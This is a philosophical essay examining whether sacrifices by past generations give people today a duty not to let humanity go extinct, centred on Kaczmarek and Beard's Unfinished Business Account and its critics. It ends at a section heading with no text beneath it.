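# Obligations to past generations as a reason against human extinction

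## Why look to the past for a reason against human extinction?

Some moral philosophers hold that the people alive now owe it to earlier generations not to let humanity die out. Most arguments against human extinction concern the people alive when it happens, who would lose years of life, or the people who would otherwise have lived later. This one concerns the dead, many of whom gave up comfort, safety or their lives for those who came after. On this view, whoever lets humanity end wastes those sacrifices and so wrongs the people who made them. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard set out the fullest version in "Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past", published in *Utilitas* online in 2019 and in print in 2020. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns criticised it in the same journal in 2022.

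Philosophers look to past generations for a reason against human extinction because the more obvious sources of reasons help less than one would expect. The approach may seem strange, since nothing that happens now can give the dead better experiences.

### The missing complainant

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but by a method that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. Would that be bad, and would these people have acted wrongly?

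The case removes almost everything that makes extinction easy to condemn. There is no war or plague, and everyone chooses to live centuries longer. If their choice is still wrong, the reason seems to be that all the people who would have come later will never exist. Parfit thought it was very wrong, given what humanity's successors could achieve over the next million or billion years. He knew that some would disagree. Pessimists think most lives contain so much suffering that it is better not to start them. The more interesting dissenters think most lives are well worth living and still see nothing wrong with the choice.

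Some of these dissenters accept what Parfit called the No Complainants Claim: an act is wrong only if there is, or will be, someone whom it wrongs. Not creating people doesn't wrong them, since they never exist. Parfit granted that the claim has moral as well as psychological force, and he connected it with contractualism, the moral theory of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On Scanlon's view, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that no one could reasonably reject. Suppose one adds that a person can reasonably reject a principle only if its acceptance would be worse for that person in some way. Then no one can reasonably reject a principle that permits everyone to choose the thousand years. The long-lived have no ground for rejecting it, since they get what they want, and the people who would otherwise have been born never exist to reject it. The choice is therefore not wrong.

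As Parfit noted, Scanlon himself did not think that claims of this kind cover the whole of morality. But philosophers have drawn similar conclusions about extinction outright. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) respond to two of them, Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick. Both had argued that the fact that many people with good lives would never be born does not make extinction wrong, and that causing it would therefore be less wrong, in at least one way, than many suppose.

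One might reply that existence is a benefit, so those who withhold it deprive someone. Parfit did believe in existential benefits, the good that people receive by being brought into a life worth living. The usual argument against them is that a benefit must leave a person better off than the alternative would have. Never existing would not have been worse for anybody, because there would have been nobody for it to be worse for, so existence benefits no one. Parfit rejected the first premise, because he thought most goods are good in themselves, whatever the alternative. He gave the example of Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. Sam's life would plainly be bad for him, even though never existing would not have been better for him. If a life can be bad for someone in this way, another life can be good for someone in the same way.

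It seems right that being brought into existence can benefit a person, but this doesn't produce a complainant. Everyone who exists has received that benefit, and if nobody comes to exist, nobody has gone without it. Parfit recognized this, and replied to the No Complainants Claim by arguing that morality involves more than avoiding complaints, which a person could do by doing nothing at all. He said it also matters to do good things for people that they would have reason to be grateful for, and that creating people with good lives is one of these things.

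A defender of the No Complainants Claim can accept nearly all of this. Acts that are good but go beyond what duty requires are *supererogatory*. Parfit observed that most people would say this of a fairly small gift to an aid agency that would save a distant child. They would say it is better to give the money, but not wrong to keep it. If continuing the human race is also supererogatory, the thousand-year people gave up something very good but did nothing wrong. Parfit meant to return to the No Complainants Claim later in the essay, but he died early on 2 January 2017, the morning after he sent the unfinished draft to a journal.

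However, Parfit's No Complainants Claim is more permissive than the narrow principle, on which an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. It allows that an act may wrong people without making them worse off, and Parfit added that some of the clearest examples are wrongs done to people after their deaths. The words "is or will be", taken strictly, would seem to exclude the dead, but he evidently meant to include them. If he was right, the thousand-year people may have a great many complainants after all.

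The complaint could matter even if other reasons outweighed it. Philosophers call a reason *pro tanto* when it has some weight but can be outweighed, as a promise to meet a friend for lunch is when a stranger collapses in the street. If the long-lived had a pro tanto reason because of what they owed the dead, that would rebut the argument that they could not have acted wrongly because there was nobody to wrong. Whether they acted wrongly, all things considered, would still depend on their other reasons.

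### The dead as partners

The idea that the dead have some stake in what the living do is much older than any philosophical discussion of extinction. Its most famous expression is in Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, published in November 1790. Burke described society as a partnership in science, in art, in every virtue and in all perfection. Because "the ends of such a partnership cannot be obtained in many generations", he wrote, the partners include not only the living but also "those who are dead, and those who are to be born" (quoted in *A Fruitful Partnership*, The Catholic Thing, 2008).

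Burke used the idea of the partnership to argue against revolution, warning his countrymen against the abstract principles of the French and defending tradition and gradual reform. Thomas Hobbes and John Locke had explained the state as the result of an agreement, and parties to an agreement can presumably make a new one. According to Law & Liberty, Burke replied that many generations had created the state through their choices over a long time, rather than by a single agreement. He held that people are born into the state and may not dissolve it at will, as they might a commercial contract.

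Burke was not discussing the end of humanity. He assumed that there would always be people "to be born", and in Parfit's case there will be none. Two of his ideas still apply: human beings share undertakings too long for any one lifetime, and the living generation does not own the whole of them. But he gave no reason why the partnership must keep taking on new partners. Business partners can all agree to wind up a firm, and nobody thinks that they wrong its founder merely by doing so. Anyone who wants to derive a duty to prevent extinction from Burke would have to say what the dead partners lose when the living ones end the partnership.

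Günther Anders, a German philosopher and leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, wrote in *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957) that if the mankind of today is killed, the mankind of the past dies with it, because once no one remembers, "there will be nothing left to remember". He developed the idea in theses for students at the Free University of Berlin, where he had taught a seminar on the moral problems of the atomic age in 1959 (reprinted as *Tesis para la Era Atómica*, 2019). Anders argued there that test explosions harm later generations as surely as the present one, so it no longer makes sense to separate the people of today from those of tomorrow. In his view, they all belong to one League of Generations, and so do their ancestors, because if the living perish, the dead die a second time and it will be as though they had never lived.

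Finneron-Burns returned to this League in *Would Conceptualizing Past, Current, and Future Generations* (2025), a medical ethics article written with the physician Susan McNair. They considered whether a similar "league of patients" would help to meet people's health needs, and concluded that it would not, because the members' needs and circumstances differ too much. In their reading, a nuclear war would affect even ancestors, because it would wreck the social and physical things those people had made and might wipe out humanity too.

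This loss differs from the one Anders described, as the thousand-year case shows. Nobody in that case destroys cities or institutions, and the libraries stand until the weather ruins them. If the dead are injured by the destruction of their works, a peaceful extinction injures them much less than a nuclear war. If they are injured by being forgotten, the two are equally bad, because both leave nobody who could remember them. But being forgotten is a weak ground for objecting to extinction. Nearly everyone who ever lived has already been forgotten as an individual, so extinction could take from them only a vague share in the remembrance of mankind as a whole. It is also unclear whether forgetting people wrongs them. Anders's image of a second death is powerful, but he offers it more as something to feel than as a step in an argument, and Finneron-Burns and McNair say only that a war would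 *affect* ancestors.

### What the living need from their successors

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler approached the subject from the opposite direction, asking what people get from assuming that others will live after them. In *The Afterlife*, lectures given at Berkeley, Scheffler (2012) used "afterlife" to mean the survival of other human beings after one's own death. He did not believe in personal survival. He claimed that this collective afterlife matters greatly to people now alive, both in its own right and because many other things matter to them only while they are confident of it.

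Scheffler began with a doomsday case in which a person will live a normal span but knows that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after her death. He expected that few people in her position would be indifferent. If so, people care about more than their own experiences. Nor would many of them weigh the end of love and creativity against the end of torture and genocide before deciding whether to mind, so their concern is not simply for the best consequences, whatever those are. Part of their dismay would come from wanting what they value to last, which is close to the very idea of valuing something. People write wills for the same reason, hoping to help sustain what they care about after they die.

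Scheffler then asks what this person would go on doing. His main example is research on a cure for cancer. A cure may be a long way off, and its purpose is to spare large numbers of people over a long period. The asteroid makes it much less likely that anyone will find the cure and leaves hardly any time to use it, so a researcher could well lose the will to carry on. Much other work has a distant goal, is meant to benefit many people over a long period, or both: a good deal of science and technology, political activism, the reform of institutions, the building of bridges, and the protection of the environment. Scheffler was less sure about novels, music and scholarship, which don't aim at a result like a cure but whose creators usually have a later audience in mind.

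Scheffler pointed out that the asteroid in the doomsday case also kills everyone the person loves, suddenly and early, and that the horror of this may overshadow any other reaction. P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* offers a case without that complication. Human beings have become infertile, so there are no more births, but nobody's life is cut short. A handout on Scheffler's argument (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2019) describes how James's characters lose interest even in immediate pleasures such as food, sex, art and the enjoyment of nature, and sink into "lassitude, depression, ill-defined malaise". Scheffler conjectured that real people would react in much the same way and would stop valuing many of the things they now value. The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing the published lectures, *Death and the Afterlife*, in Boston Review, called this reaction demoralization and thought it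 understandable quite apart from how people feel about their own deaths.

A novel is not evidence of how people would behave, and Scheffler did not claim it was. He called his descriptions conjectures and said that the "we" in them meant himself and anyone who shared his attitudes. The cancer example, however, depends little on psychology. A project whose whole point is to benefit later people loses most of that point if there will be no later people, regardless of how the researcher feels.

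If Scheffler is right, people now alive have a complaint against extinction, because their work and traditions would lose much of their sense. A contractualist can accept this without claiming that we owe anything to possible people. But because the reason belongs to the living, they can waive it, as everyone in Parfit's story seems to have done. The people in that story may also need successors less than people with ordinary lifespans do. A researcher with nine hundred years ahead of her can expect to see the cure and watch it do good for centuries, so she might not become demoralized until quite near the end. And after the last person dies, no one is left whose activities could lose their point.

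Past people were once in the position Scheffler describes, since they planted, built and taught on the assumption that others would follow. But they had confidence in successors while they lived, and a later extinction cannot take that from them retroactively. Something that may happen in the twenty-second century did not make a medieval mason less motivated to work. To establish a duty to the dead, one would therefore have to go beyond Scheffler's argument and show that the worth of what past people did depends on whether successors actually come and make use of it, and that the living owe it to those people to see that this happens. Scheffler gives some support for the first claim, because he argues that events after a person's death can matter to that person beforehand, but he gives none for the second. He uses the idea of custodianship to explain why people value taking part in a tradition,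 but his custodians look after something for the future, and he leaves open whether they answer to anyone in the past.

### Hopes, trust and a debt passed on

In a talk at a London conference, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2019) previewed his book *The Precipice*, which gives five moral grounds for protecting humanity from existential catastrophe. He means extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. One of the five grounds is humanity's relation to its past, though Ord said the future inspires him most. Some ten thousand generations built up the knowledge, institutions and prosperity that people now enjoy. Ord said he owes them everything, but about a hundred billion of these people are dead, so he cannot return even a small fraction of the favour. He argued that if the present generation were to "drop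 the baton", it would fail its ancestors in three ways. It would not achieve the dreams they had as they worked for a just world. It would betray their trust that their heirs would preserve their legacy and hand it on. And it would fail in any duty to help the next generation as earlier ones helped it.

The three rest on different relations, so one can fail without the others failing. Hopes are the most widespread, because almost everybody has had some for their descendants, but they are also the least binding. Past people hoped that their dynasty or sect would triumph, and no one thinks the living do wrong by disappointing those hopes. A hope alone doesn't create a duty. Trust is a stronger basis for one, because people who trust others often act on it and take losses they would otherwise have avoided. But trust normally binds only a person who has invited or accepted it, and the living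 did neither.

The duty to pay forward comes nearest to ordinary ideas about debt. But if it is owed to the next generation, it lapses when there is no next generation, and the thousand-year people again do not violate it. It can count against extinction only if it is owed to the benefactors themselves and discharged by helping the next generation, as a student might repay a dead teacher by teaching others. Ord didn't say which he had in mind, and he spoke only of "any duty" of this kind that people may have. He is just as cautious in the book. In a passage that readers have posted on Goodreads' *The Precipice Quotes*, he writes that neglecting existential risk *might* wrong the people of the past as well as those of the future.

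Ord also mentioned, separately from these three losses, that extinction would ruin every cathedral and temple and erase every poem in every language. That gives the living a reason to cherish what is valuable from the past, but it isn't obvious that they owe this to the people who made it. A collector can look after an anonymous carving without owing that care to the carver.

Burke and Scheffler expressed similar ideas earlier, but Kaczmarek and Beard's article cites neither of them. The article also starts from a narrower relation than partnership, memory or hope. Its central principle, the Unfinished Business Account, concerns what others owe to people whose great voluntary sacrifice has made some good possible.

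## How could sacrifices made long ago create a duty to keep humanity going?

Kaczmarek and Beard's *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) supports this principle with a case called Liver Transplant. Jeff is very sick, through no fault of his own, and needs a new liver. Michael, a stranger with no duty to help him, donates part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff could now live about forty more years. Instead, he drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months after the operation.

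Most people will think Jeff did something wrong, and that it had something to do with Michael. If Jeff had looked after himself, each year that Michael gave up would have produced four years of life for somebody else. As it was, Michael lost thirty times as much life as Jeff gained.

Jeff can also be criticized for ruining his own health and perhaps using up an operation that another patient needed. Those criticisms would still apply if the liver had come from someone who died in a road accident, but there would be less to object to, because nobody would have given up ten years of life so that Jeff could have four months. Kaczmarek and Beard want to explain that difference.

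### What makes a sacrifice worthwhile

They separate two questions that are easily confused when someone asks whether a sacrifice was "worth it". The first is whether Michael acted well. He did, and nothing Jeff does afterwards can change that, because Michael had good reason to expect that his loss would give a sick man decades of life. The second is whether other people respond properly to the harm Michael accepted. That question stays open after the operation for as long as anyone can still use what he gave.

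Moral worthwhileness, which belongs to the second question, is how much the good a sacrifice does makes up for the harm the giver accepted. Michael's sacrifice was admirable but not very worthwhile, because four months of life make up for very little of a ten-year loss.

In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns argued that the idea of realising a sacrifice's benefits is ambiguous, and she looked for the point at which a sacrifice becomes worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard deny that they need such a point in their reply, *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, because a sacrifice can be worthwhile to a greater or lesser degree. If Jeff had lived for twenty years, he would have gained twice what Michael lost, and the sacrifice would have been worthwhile by any ordinary standard. Forty years would have made it more worthwhile, and Jeff would still have had a reason to aim for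 them.

Humanity has already gained much from what earlier people gave up. If the duty ended once past sacrifices had been made worthwhile enough, one could argue that the living had met it long ago and were free to let humanity end. But Kaczmarek and Beard hold that there is always some reason to make a past sacrifice more worthwhile. Whether anyone has a duty to act on that reason therefore depends heavily on how much they would have to give up.

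### When does a sacrifice bind other people?

According to the Unfinished Business Account, a beneficiary wrongs a benefactor if he fails to promote the good she made possible for him. This holds when she made a great personal sacrifice that duty did not require, and reasonably judged that it would enable him to achieve a greater good.

A sacrifice can create such a duty only if it is voluntary and goes beyond what the person making it already owed. Suppose Michael had poisoned Jeff, owed him a liver in compensation, and gave him one. Jeff would only have received what he was due, and Michael could hardly complain about what Jeff did with it.

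The sacrifice must also be great. If Michael had given only a pint of blood, he could not complain about Jeff's drinking. It is less clear whether a great *risk* is enough. Archer, in *Supererogation and The Intentions of The Agent*, describes how Wesley Autrey jumped onto the New York subway tracks in 2007 and held down a man who had fallen, while a train stopped above them. Both men lived. If the man had gone on to throw his life away, it would be odd if Autrey's complaint depended on whether the train had hit him. It seems best to count serious risks as sacrifices, although the principle does not mention risk.

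The giver must reasonably judge that the good will follow. This condition depends on what she had reason to believe when she acted, so later events cannot disqualify her. But if Jeff's body had rejected the liver at once, the gift would have made no good possible, and he would have had nothing to promote. A donor who acted on a horoscope would have no complaint under this principle, even if the patient did well and then wasted his recovery, which seems a little harsh.

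Finally, the good must be greater than the sacrifice, as forty years is greater than ten. Kaczmarek and Beard later came to doubt this condition. Suppose Jeff is old and a new liver could give him at most six more years. Michael knows this and gives up ten years of his own life anyway. Jeff drinks himself to death in four months, as before. Under the original condition, Jeff does not wrong Michael, since six years are fewer than ten, but this seems mistaken. According to common sense, people may give up more than others will gain, and it is even honourable to do so. It is hard to see why a more generous giver should have less of a complaint when the beneficiary wastes the gift.

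As a quick fix, Kaczmarek and Beard suggest replacing "a greater good" with "some good", though they warn that there might be other complications. One arises if a man gives up ten years of his life so that his neighbour can spend one pleasant afternoon at the seaside. Under the amended wording, the neighbour wrongs him by staying at home. The requirement of reasonable judgment doesn't rule this out, because the man correctly judges that his neighbour would enjoy the trip. Kaczmarek and Beard could say that the neighbour's reason to go is very weak because so little good is at stake, but then the strength of the reason cannot depend only on how much the giver lost.

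### From one patient to humanity

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in continuous prose, but their reasoning about extinction comes to roughly this:

1. If a person makes a great voluntary sacrifice beyond her duty, reasonably judging that it will enable others to achieve a greater good, those others wrong her if they fail to promote the good she made possible.
2. Many past people made sacrifices of this kind for the good of posterity.
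3. The people alive now have inherited what those sacrifices made possible, and they hold it for later people as well as for themselves.
4. Much of the good that the sacrifices made possible lies in the future, and will come about only if humanity survives.
5. People who cause human extinction fail to promote that good.
6. Therefore, people who cause human extinction wrong the past people who made those sacrifices.

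If the argument works, past people have the complaint that the No Complainants Claim requires, and the unborn don't need to have one. According to Kaczmarek and Beard, the good lives of future people matter here solely for the sake of the past people whose sacrifices those lives would make more worthwhile. However, Premise 4 assumes that existence can be good for future people, which Finneron-Burns disputes.

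Liver Transplant supports the first premise at most. The other premises concern people who never met their beneficiaries and could not have imagined most of what has come of their sacrifices. Kaczmarek and Beard therefore extend the case so that Jeff stays sober and goes on to cure cancer. Michael's ten years have now achieved far more than he hoped, and it would be strange to ignore the cure because he did not foresee it. Under the principle, whether a sacrifice qualifies depends on the good the giver expected, but the beneficiaries ought to promote whatever good it actually made possible, which may be much larger. For example, if a woman drained a marsh for her grandchildren's sake and a city now stands there, the city is part of the good to be promoted even if she never imagined it.

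I doubt that the cancer case shows quite as much as the argument needs, however.

The cure would make Michael's sacrifice more worthwhile, but that doesn't mean Jeff owed it to him. If Jeff had the talent to cure cancer and spent forty healthy years as a gardener instead, few people would say that he wronged Michael. Kaczmarek and Beard could reply that Jeff had a reason to do the research, but that his own wishes for his life outweighed that reason.

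The extension to humanity also depends on who counts as a beneficiary. Kaczmarek and Beard hold that Paul, a stranger who received nothing from Michael, owes him nothing. Paul may think it a pity that Jeff drinks, but he has no duty to make Michael's sacrifice worthwhile. People alive today often seem to be in Paul's position. If someone in the fourteenth century died to save a neighbour, the neighbour benefited, and it is unclear why anyone else should have inherited the neighbour's obligations.

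They answer that some gifts are meant for posterity rather than for any single recipient. Each generation that inherits such a gift benefits from it, but also holds it in trust for later generations the giver meant to help. If a farmer plants an orchard for her descendants, her grandchildren may eat the fruit, but if they cut down the trees for firewood, they take something she meant for others too.

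Environmental law contains a similar idea. In *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* (2024), Edith Brown Weiss recalls her 1984 proposal that humanity holds the planet's natural and cultural resources in trust for all its generations, so that each generation is both a beneficiary and a trustee for later ones. But her trust requires each generation to pass the planet on in no worse condition than it received it, and Parfit's thousand-year people could keep the planet in perfect order until the last of them died. Grandchildren who know they will be the last of the family also take nothing from anyone when they cut down the orchard. Trusteeship explains what the living should do with an inheritance if they will have successors, but not why they should have successors. To explain that, Kaczmarek and Beard need the further claim that ending the line wastes what the giver did. Ordinarily, the beneficiaries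 of a trust can complain about a careless trustee. In Kaczmarek and Beard's argument, the person who set up the trust can complain, so there can be a complaint even if no later beneficiary ever exists.

### Bad luck and the Sun

If extinction makes past sacrifices less worthwhile, its cause doesn't matter. An unforeseen asteroid would cut short the benefits of those sacrifices just as a collective decision to die out would. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but it would be absurd to conclude that this will wrong the dead, or that the last human beings will wrong them by failing to survive it.

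The principle doesn't have this consequence, because what wrongs the giver is a failure to *promote* the good. Suppose Jeff never touches a drink, but a bus kills him four months after the operation. Michael's sacrifice turns out to be exactly as worthwhile as in the original case, but Jeff has not wronged him, because the wrong depends on what beneficiaries do to make the sacrifice worthwhile, not on how worthwhile it turns out to be. People who ignored an asteroid that they could easily have deflected would be more like the Jeff who drinks. The fact that the Sun will end life on Earth anyway doesn't excuse them, since Jeff was also going to die eventually.

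### What the givers had in mind

Few people in the past can have intended their sacrifices to secure humanity's survival. Moynihan argues in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that the idea of human extinction is only a few centuries old. People have always prophesied the end of the world, but ancient myths do not include the idea of a physical universe that carries on after human beings have gone. For most of history, then, nobody could have made a sacrifice to prevent extinction in the modern sense.

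Kaczmarek and Beard can answer that the people who made sacrifices need not have aimed at humanity's survival. Michael wanted Jeff to live, and Jeff has a reason not to drink even if Michael never thought about alcohol. In their reply to Finneron-Burns, they add that people who leave unfinished business to others expect those others to respond to moral reasons rather than to the givers' wishes and hopes. If the good that a sacrifice made possible depends on humanity's survival, the beneficiaries have a reason to secure that survival, whether or not the giver thought of it. Critics dispute whether this kind of expectation amounts to trust.

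Intentions still matter, though, because they help determine which acts are supererogatory. The philosopher David Heyd held that such an act must aim at somebody else's good. Archer gives the example of two women whose large payments to a charity save hundreds of people from starvation. Julie meant to give the money, but Jane was trying to move it between her own accounts and would like it back. Only Julie did something supererogatory. Archer thinks Heyd's condition is too strict and that another kind of moral intention would be enough, but Jane had no such intention either. So past people who benefited posterity by accident have no complaint under the Unfinished Business Account. If they did mean to help someone, it matters whom. A person who thought only of her neighbour made the neighbour her beneficiary, which puts people today back in Paul's position. This version of the objection seems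 stronger to me than the one about extinction, and it makes the second premise depend on history.

### Which past people qualify?

Kaczmarek and Beard's historical examples include abolitionists and people who endured the Black Death. They do not check each example against every condition of their principle, so the test that follows is not theirs.

Abolitionists are a good example of people whose sacrifices might create a duty to keep humanity going. Many gave up their safety, and some their lives, when they could have stayed at home, and they could reasonably expect a great good to come of it. Even if they had a duty to oppose slavery, hardly anyone thinks it required them to die for the cause. At least some were also thinking beyond the people then enslaved. In *The Liberator* of 1 January 1831, the American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison wrote that people would feel his influence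 "in coming years" as a blessing, and that posterity would testify that he was right.

People who merely endured the Black Death don't qualify. Later generations exist because some of them survived, but they did not choose the plague for anyone's benefit. Some of their contemporaries did choose to make sacrifices. Literary Hub's *How Medieval Doctors, Christian and Muslim, Treated the Black Death* quotes an eyewitness who reported that by the summer of 1348, 500 bodies a day were leaving the Hôtel-Dieu hospital in Paris for burial, while its nursing sisters stayed at their work. Their sacrifice was voluntary and very great, though some might say that their vocation made it no more than their duty. But as far as one can tell, they made it for their patients, not for posterity.

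The Irish friar John Clyn is nearly the opposite case. He recorded the plague for posterity, and according to The Irish Times' *Witness to catastrophe* he left spare parchment in case "any of the race of Adam" should survive to continue the work. His chronicle stops suddenly in early 1349, and the plague probably killed him. Clyn was clearly thinking of later people, and even wondered whether there would be any, but he gave them writing and parchment and did not accept death for their sake.

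The principle also has the uncomfortable implication that people who suffered under compulsion have no such complaint. An abolitionist who died fighting slavery can complain if humanity throws away what he made possible, but an enslaved woman whose forced labour helped to build a country cannot, even though she may have lost more and had no choice. Suppose thieves had cut out part of Michael's liver and sold it to a hospital, which gave it to Jeff. Jeff would seem to have at least as much reason not to waste it as if Michael had donated it willingly. Perhaps he would owe this to Michael for some other reason, such as respect for a victim, but then the voluntary sacrifice explains less of the original case than it first appeared to.

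It is also not obvious that what people owe to victims could count against extinction. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, argues that past injustice gives people reasons to remember it and make amends, but no compelling reason to perpetuate the species. Knutzen's own view has a similar name to Kaczmarek and Beard's but is quite different. For Knutzen, the unfinished business belongs to humanity as a whole, with science as the main example, and extinction would be bad because it would cut short a valuable development, even if it wronged nobody.

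So the second premise is true of fewer people than the examples suggest. This may not matter much for answering the No Complainants Claim, because if extinction wrongs even one abolitionist, it is false that it wrongs no one. It matters more for the strength of the reason against extinction, if that strength grows with the number of people who have a complaint and with what they gave up.

The people who most clearly had humanity's survival in mind are recent. Kaczmarek and Beard mention Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who disobeyed military orders so that nuclear weapons would not be fired, and Bertrand Russell, who sought arrest to draw attention to the danger. They use these cases to show that people are grateful for such acts, not to test their principle. The three men meet the principle's condition about posterity better than almost anyone before them, but they meet its other conditions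 less well. Russell's arrest was a modest sacrifice compared with ten years of life. Petrov and Arkhipov took serious risks, but refusing to help start a nuclear war may well have been their duty. Kaczmarek and Beard also suggest that people who recognise how good future lives could be may be inspired to make sacrifices for them. Anyone who gave up a great deal for that reason would have a more direct complaint against extinction than the nursing sisters of Paris.

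## Can the living wrong the dead by wasting a gift they never asked for?

Suppose an abolitionist gave his life in 1850, partly for the sake of future generations, and humanity now decides to die out. The decision cannot shorten his life, disappoint him or take anything from him. It is hard to see how anyone could be doing anything to him, and just as hard to see how people who were not yet born and never asked for his help could owe him anything.

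### Wrongs without losses

The abolitionist can no longer lose anything. If the choice that Parfit's thousand-year people make isn't worse for the dead, it is worse for no one, so anyone who accepts the narrow principle must conclude that it isn't wrong.

The No Complainants Claim doesn't have this result, because we can wrong people without making them worse off. If a man secretly reads his sister's diary, he wrongs her even if she never finds out and nothing comes of it. The argument from past sacrifices can therefore work against people who hold the No Complainants Claim, its intended target, but not against people who hold the narrow principle. Kaczmarek and Beard associate the narrow principle with people who deny that anything can be good for a person unless it is also better for that person, and they think few will accept that position.

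They do write that a failure to produce later benefits could make the harms of past sacrifices "worse", which sounds like a claim that the dead lose something. But the abolitionist lost the same number of years whatever happens now, and only the amount of good to set against that loss changes.

But the sister is alive when her brother opens her diary, whereas the abolitionist is dead. It is hard to say who could hold the rights of the dead, since they no longer exist, yet if they have no rights, it is hard to say why an executor shouldn't burn the will and keep the house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that theories of rights disagree about this old dilemma. On the Will Theory, a person has a right only if she can exercise it against others, so the dead have none. On the Interest Theory, a right protects a person's interests whether or not she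 can demand or waive anything, so the dead can have rights, provided that people have interests in what happens after they die.

The American philosopher Carl Wellman, a Will Theorist, offered a way out of this dilemma in his book *Real Rights* (1995). He held that the dead have no rights, but that the rights they had in life can create "surviving duties", which continue after they die. If a woman promises her dying father that she will publish his poems, he acquires a right and she acquires a duty. Once he dies, he can no longer insist that she keep her promise, but she still has the duty created by the right he held while alive.

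Wellman's idea works well for promises but less well for extinction. The daughter already had her duty when her father died, but nobody alive today had a duty to anyone in 1850 that could have survived that person's death. To extend the idea to the abolitionist, we have to suppose he had a right against everybody, including people not yet born, that they not waste what he gave them. Rights of that kind aren't absurd. A historian born in 1990 who knowingly invents crimes for a man who died in 1850 seems to wrong him, if anyone can wrong the dead.

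The two parties don't have to be alive at the same time, either. Karnein (2015), in *Climate Change and Justice between Nonoverlapping Generations*, borrows an example from Joel Feinberg in which someone plants a bomb under a kindergarten, set to go off in six years. None of the five-year-olds it will kill has been born yet. Karnein thinks the bomber still violates their rights, and surely this is correct. But unlike the children, whom the bomb eventually kills, the abolitionist will never be affected by anything that happens now.

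Followers of Epicurus say this difference is decisive, because harm needs a victim and after death there isn't one. Feinberg and George Pitcher replied in the 1980s that the victim is the person who was once alive. In Pitcher's example, if the world blew up under Ronald Reagan's successor, the explosion would make it true that Reagan had been the second-to-last president all along, without changing anything in the past. In the same way, a man who gives up his life for a cause that will later collapse is already giving it up for a doomed cause, though he can't know it.

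If Pitcher and Feinberg are right, extinction might be worse for the abolitionist, and the argument would then satisfy even the narrow principle. But we would also have to say that a man who died content in 1850 had a slightly worse life because of something that happens in 2500, and that nobody can know exactly how well any benefactor's life went until the human race has ended. Some people will accept that, while others will think it shows that something is wrong with this idea of a life going well.

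It seems safer to say that the living can wrong the dead without harming them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such view, on which people owe respect to the highly valuable goods that their predecessors left to them and to later people. They should therefore not wilfully destroy those goods, or the social practices that let people pursue projects directed at the future. They owe this to past people and to their contemporaries, even though future people stand to gain from it. The dead, unlike the contemporaries in Parfit's case, have not agreed that people should stop having children. But this is mainly a duty not to destroy things, and it is debatable whether people who simply have no children destroy anything. The Unfinished Business Account is more demanding, because it requires beneficiaries to *promote* the good that a sacrifice made possible.

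### The neighbours' new kitchen

If the abolitionist suffers no harm, something else has to explain why wasting his sacrifice wrongs him. Kaczmarek and Beard originally suggested that a person who makes a sacrifice for someone's good entrusts the beneficiary with a duty to get as much value from it as possible. This looks like the right sort of explanation, because betraying someone's trust wrongs that person.

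Finneron-Burns objects that trust requires a prior agreement, and no agreement is possible between the living and their forebears. In her example, as Kaczmarek and Beard report it, someone gives the neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, but they renovate their kitchen instead. She says the neighbours haven't betrayed any trust.

Kaczmarek and Beard say that the neighbours wronged the giver, but with adequate justification. The giver parted with a fortune expecting the neighbours to make the most of it, as they ought to have done. This sort of trust needs no agreement. The neighbours wronged the giver by disregarding the reasons that the sacrifice created, not by going against the giver's wishes. Still, giving up their dream kitchen for the college fund would have been a sacrifice of their own, and that may be too much to ask. Moral philosophers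 often hold that people have an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give their own lives more weight than an impartial observer would. Under this prerogative, the neighbours were allowed not to set up the fund, even though they had a reason to.

One can believe this and still wonder whether trust matters. Suppose the giver had thought her neighbours would probably spend the whole gift on marble worktops. On Kaczmarek and Beard's view, her sacrifice would have created the same reasons. And if she trusts them to do what they ought to do, her trust can't be the reason they ought to do it. A driver trusts other drivers to stop at red lights, but they ought to stop whether or not he trusts them.

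Kaczmarek and Beard allow that "trust" may be the wrong word. They rely instead on the case of Jeff and his liver, which they think shows that some sacrifices give other people reasons. Their statement of the Unfinished Business Account doesn't mention trust, so they can drop the idea without rewording the principle.

Giving up the appeal to trust weakens the argument, though, because trust was supposed to explain why the duty is owed to the giver. Finneron-Burns can agree that the neighbours had *a* reason to spend the money on education, since education is valuable, and deny that they owed it to anyone but perhaps their children. Without trust, the claim that Jeff wrongs Michael has to rest directly on the judgment that he does. Many people share that judgment, and a theory has to start somewhere. Respect might be a better explanation than trust. If somebody gave up ten years of life for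 something, treating it as if it had required no sacrifice treats those years as if they did not matter. Respect doesn't require agreement, and people can fail to show it to someone who will never know.

The reply to Finneron-Burns also has the mostly welcome consequence that the living need not pursue ends they reject, even when their ancestors made great sacrifices for them. For Kaczmarek and Beard, the reasons that bind the heirs don't depend on what the givers wished. A soldier who died defending slavery therefore has no claim on anyone to defend it now. If the living had to fulfil the hopes of the dead, they would owe something dreadful to him and to the many men who died spreading their religion by force. Or suppose a missionary ruined her health building a school for converts, and it now teaches biology to children of every faith. Her heirs do nothing wrong by keeping the school and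 no longer seeking converts.

But the missionary might have been horrified. On Kaczmarek and Beard's view, the living must make her sacrifice more worthwhile solely for her sake, and it is a little strange to do for her sake what she would have begged them not to do. Parents sometimes act for a child's sake against the child's wishes, but they can hope the child will come to agree, and the missionary never will. The more the living correct the dead, the more they seem to be doing what they would have thought right anyway, rather than fulfilling an obligation to the dead.

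### A toffee apple from a stranger

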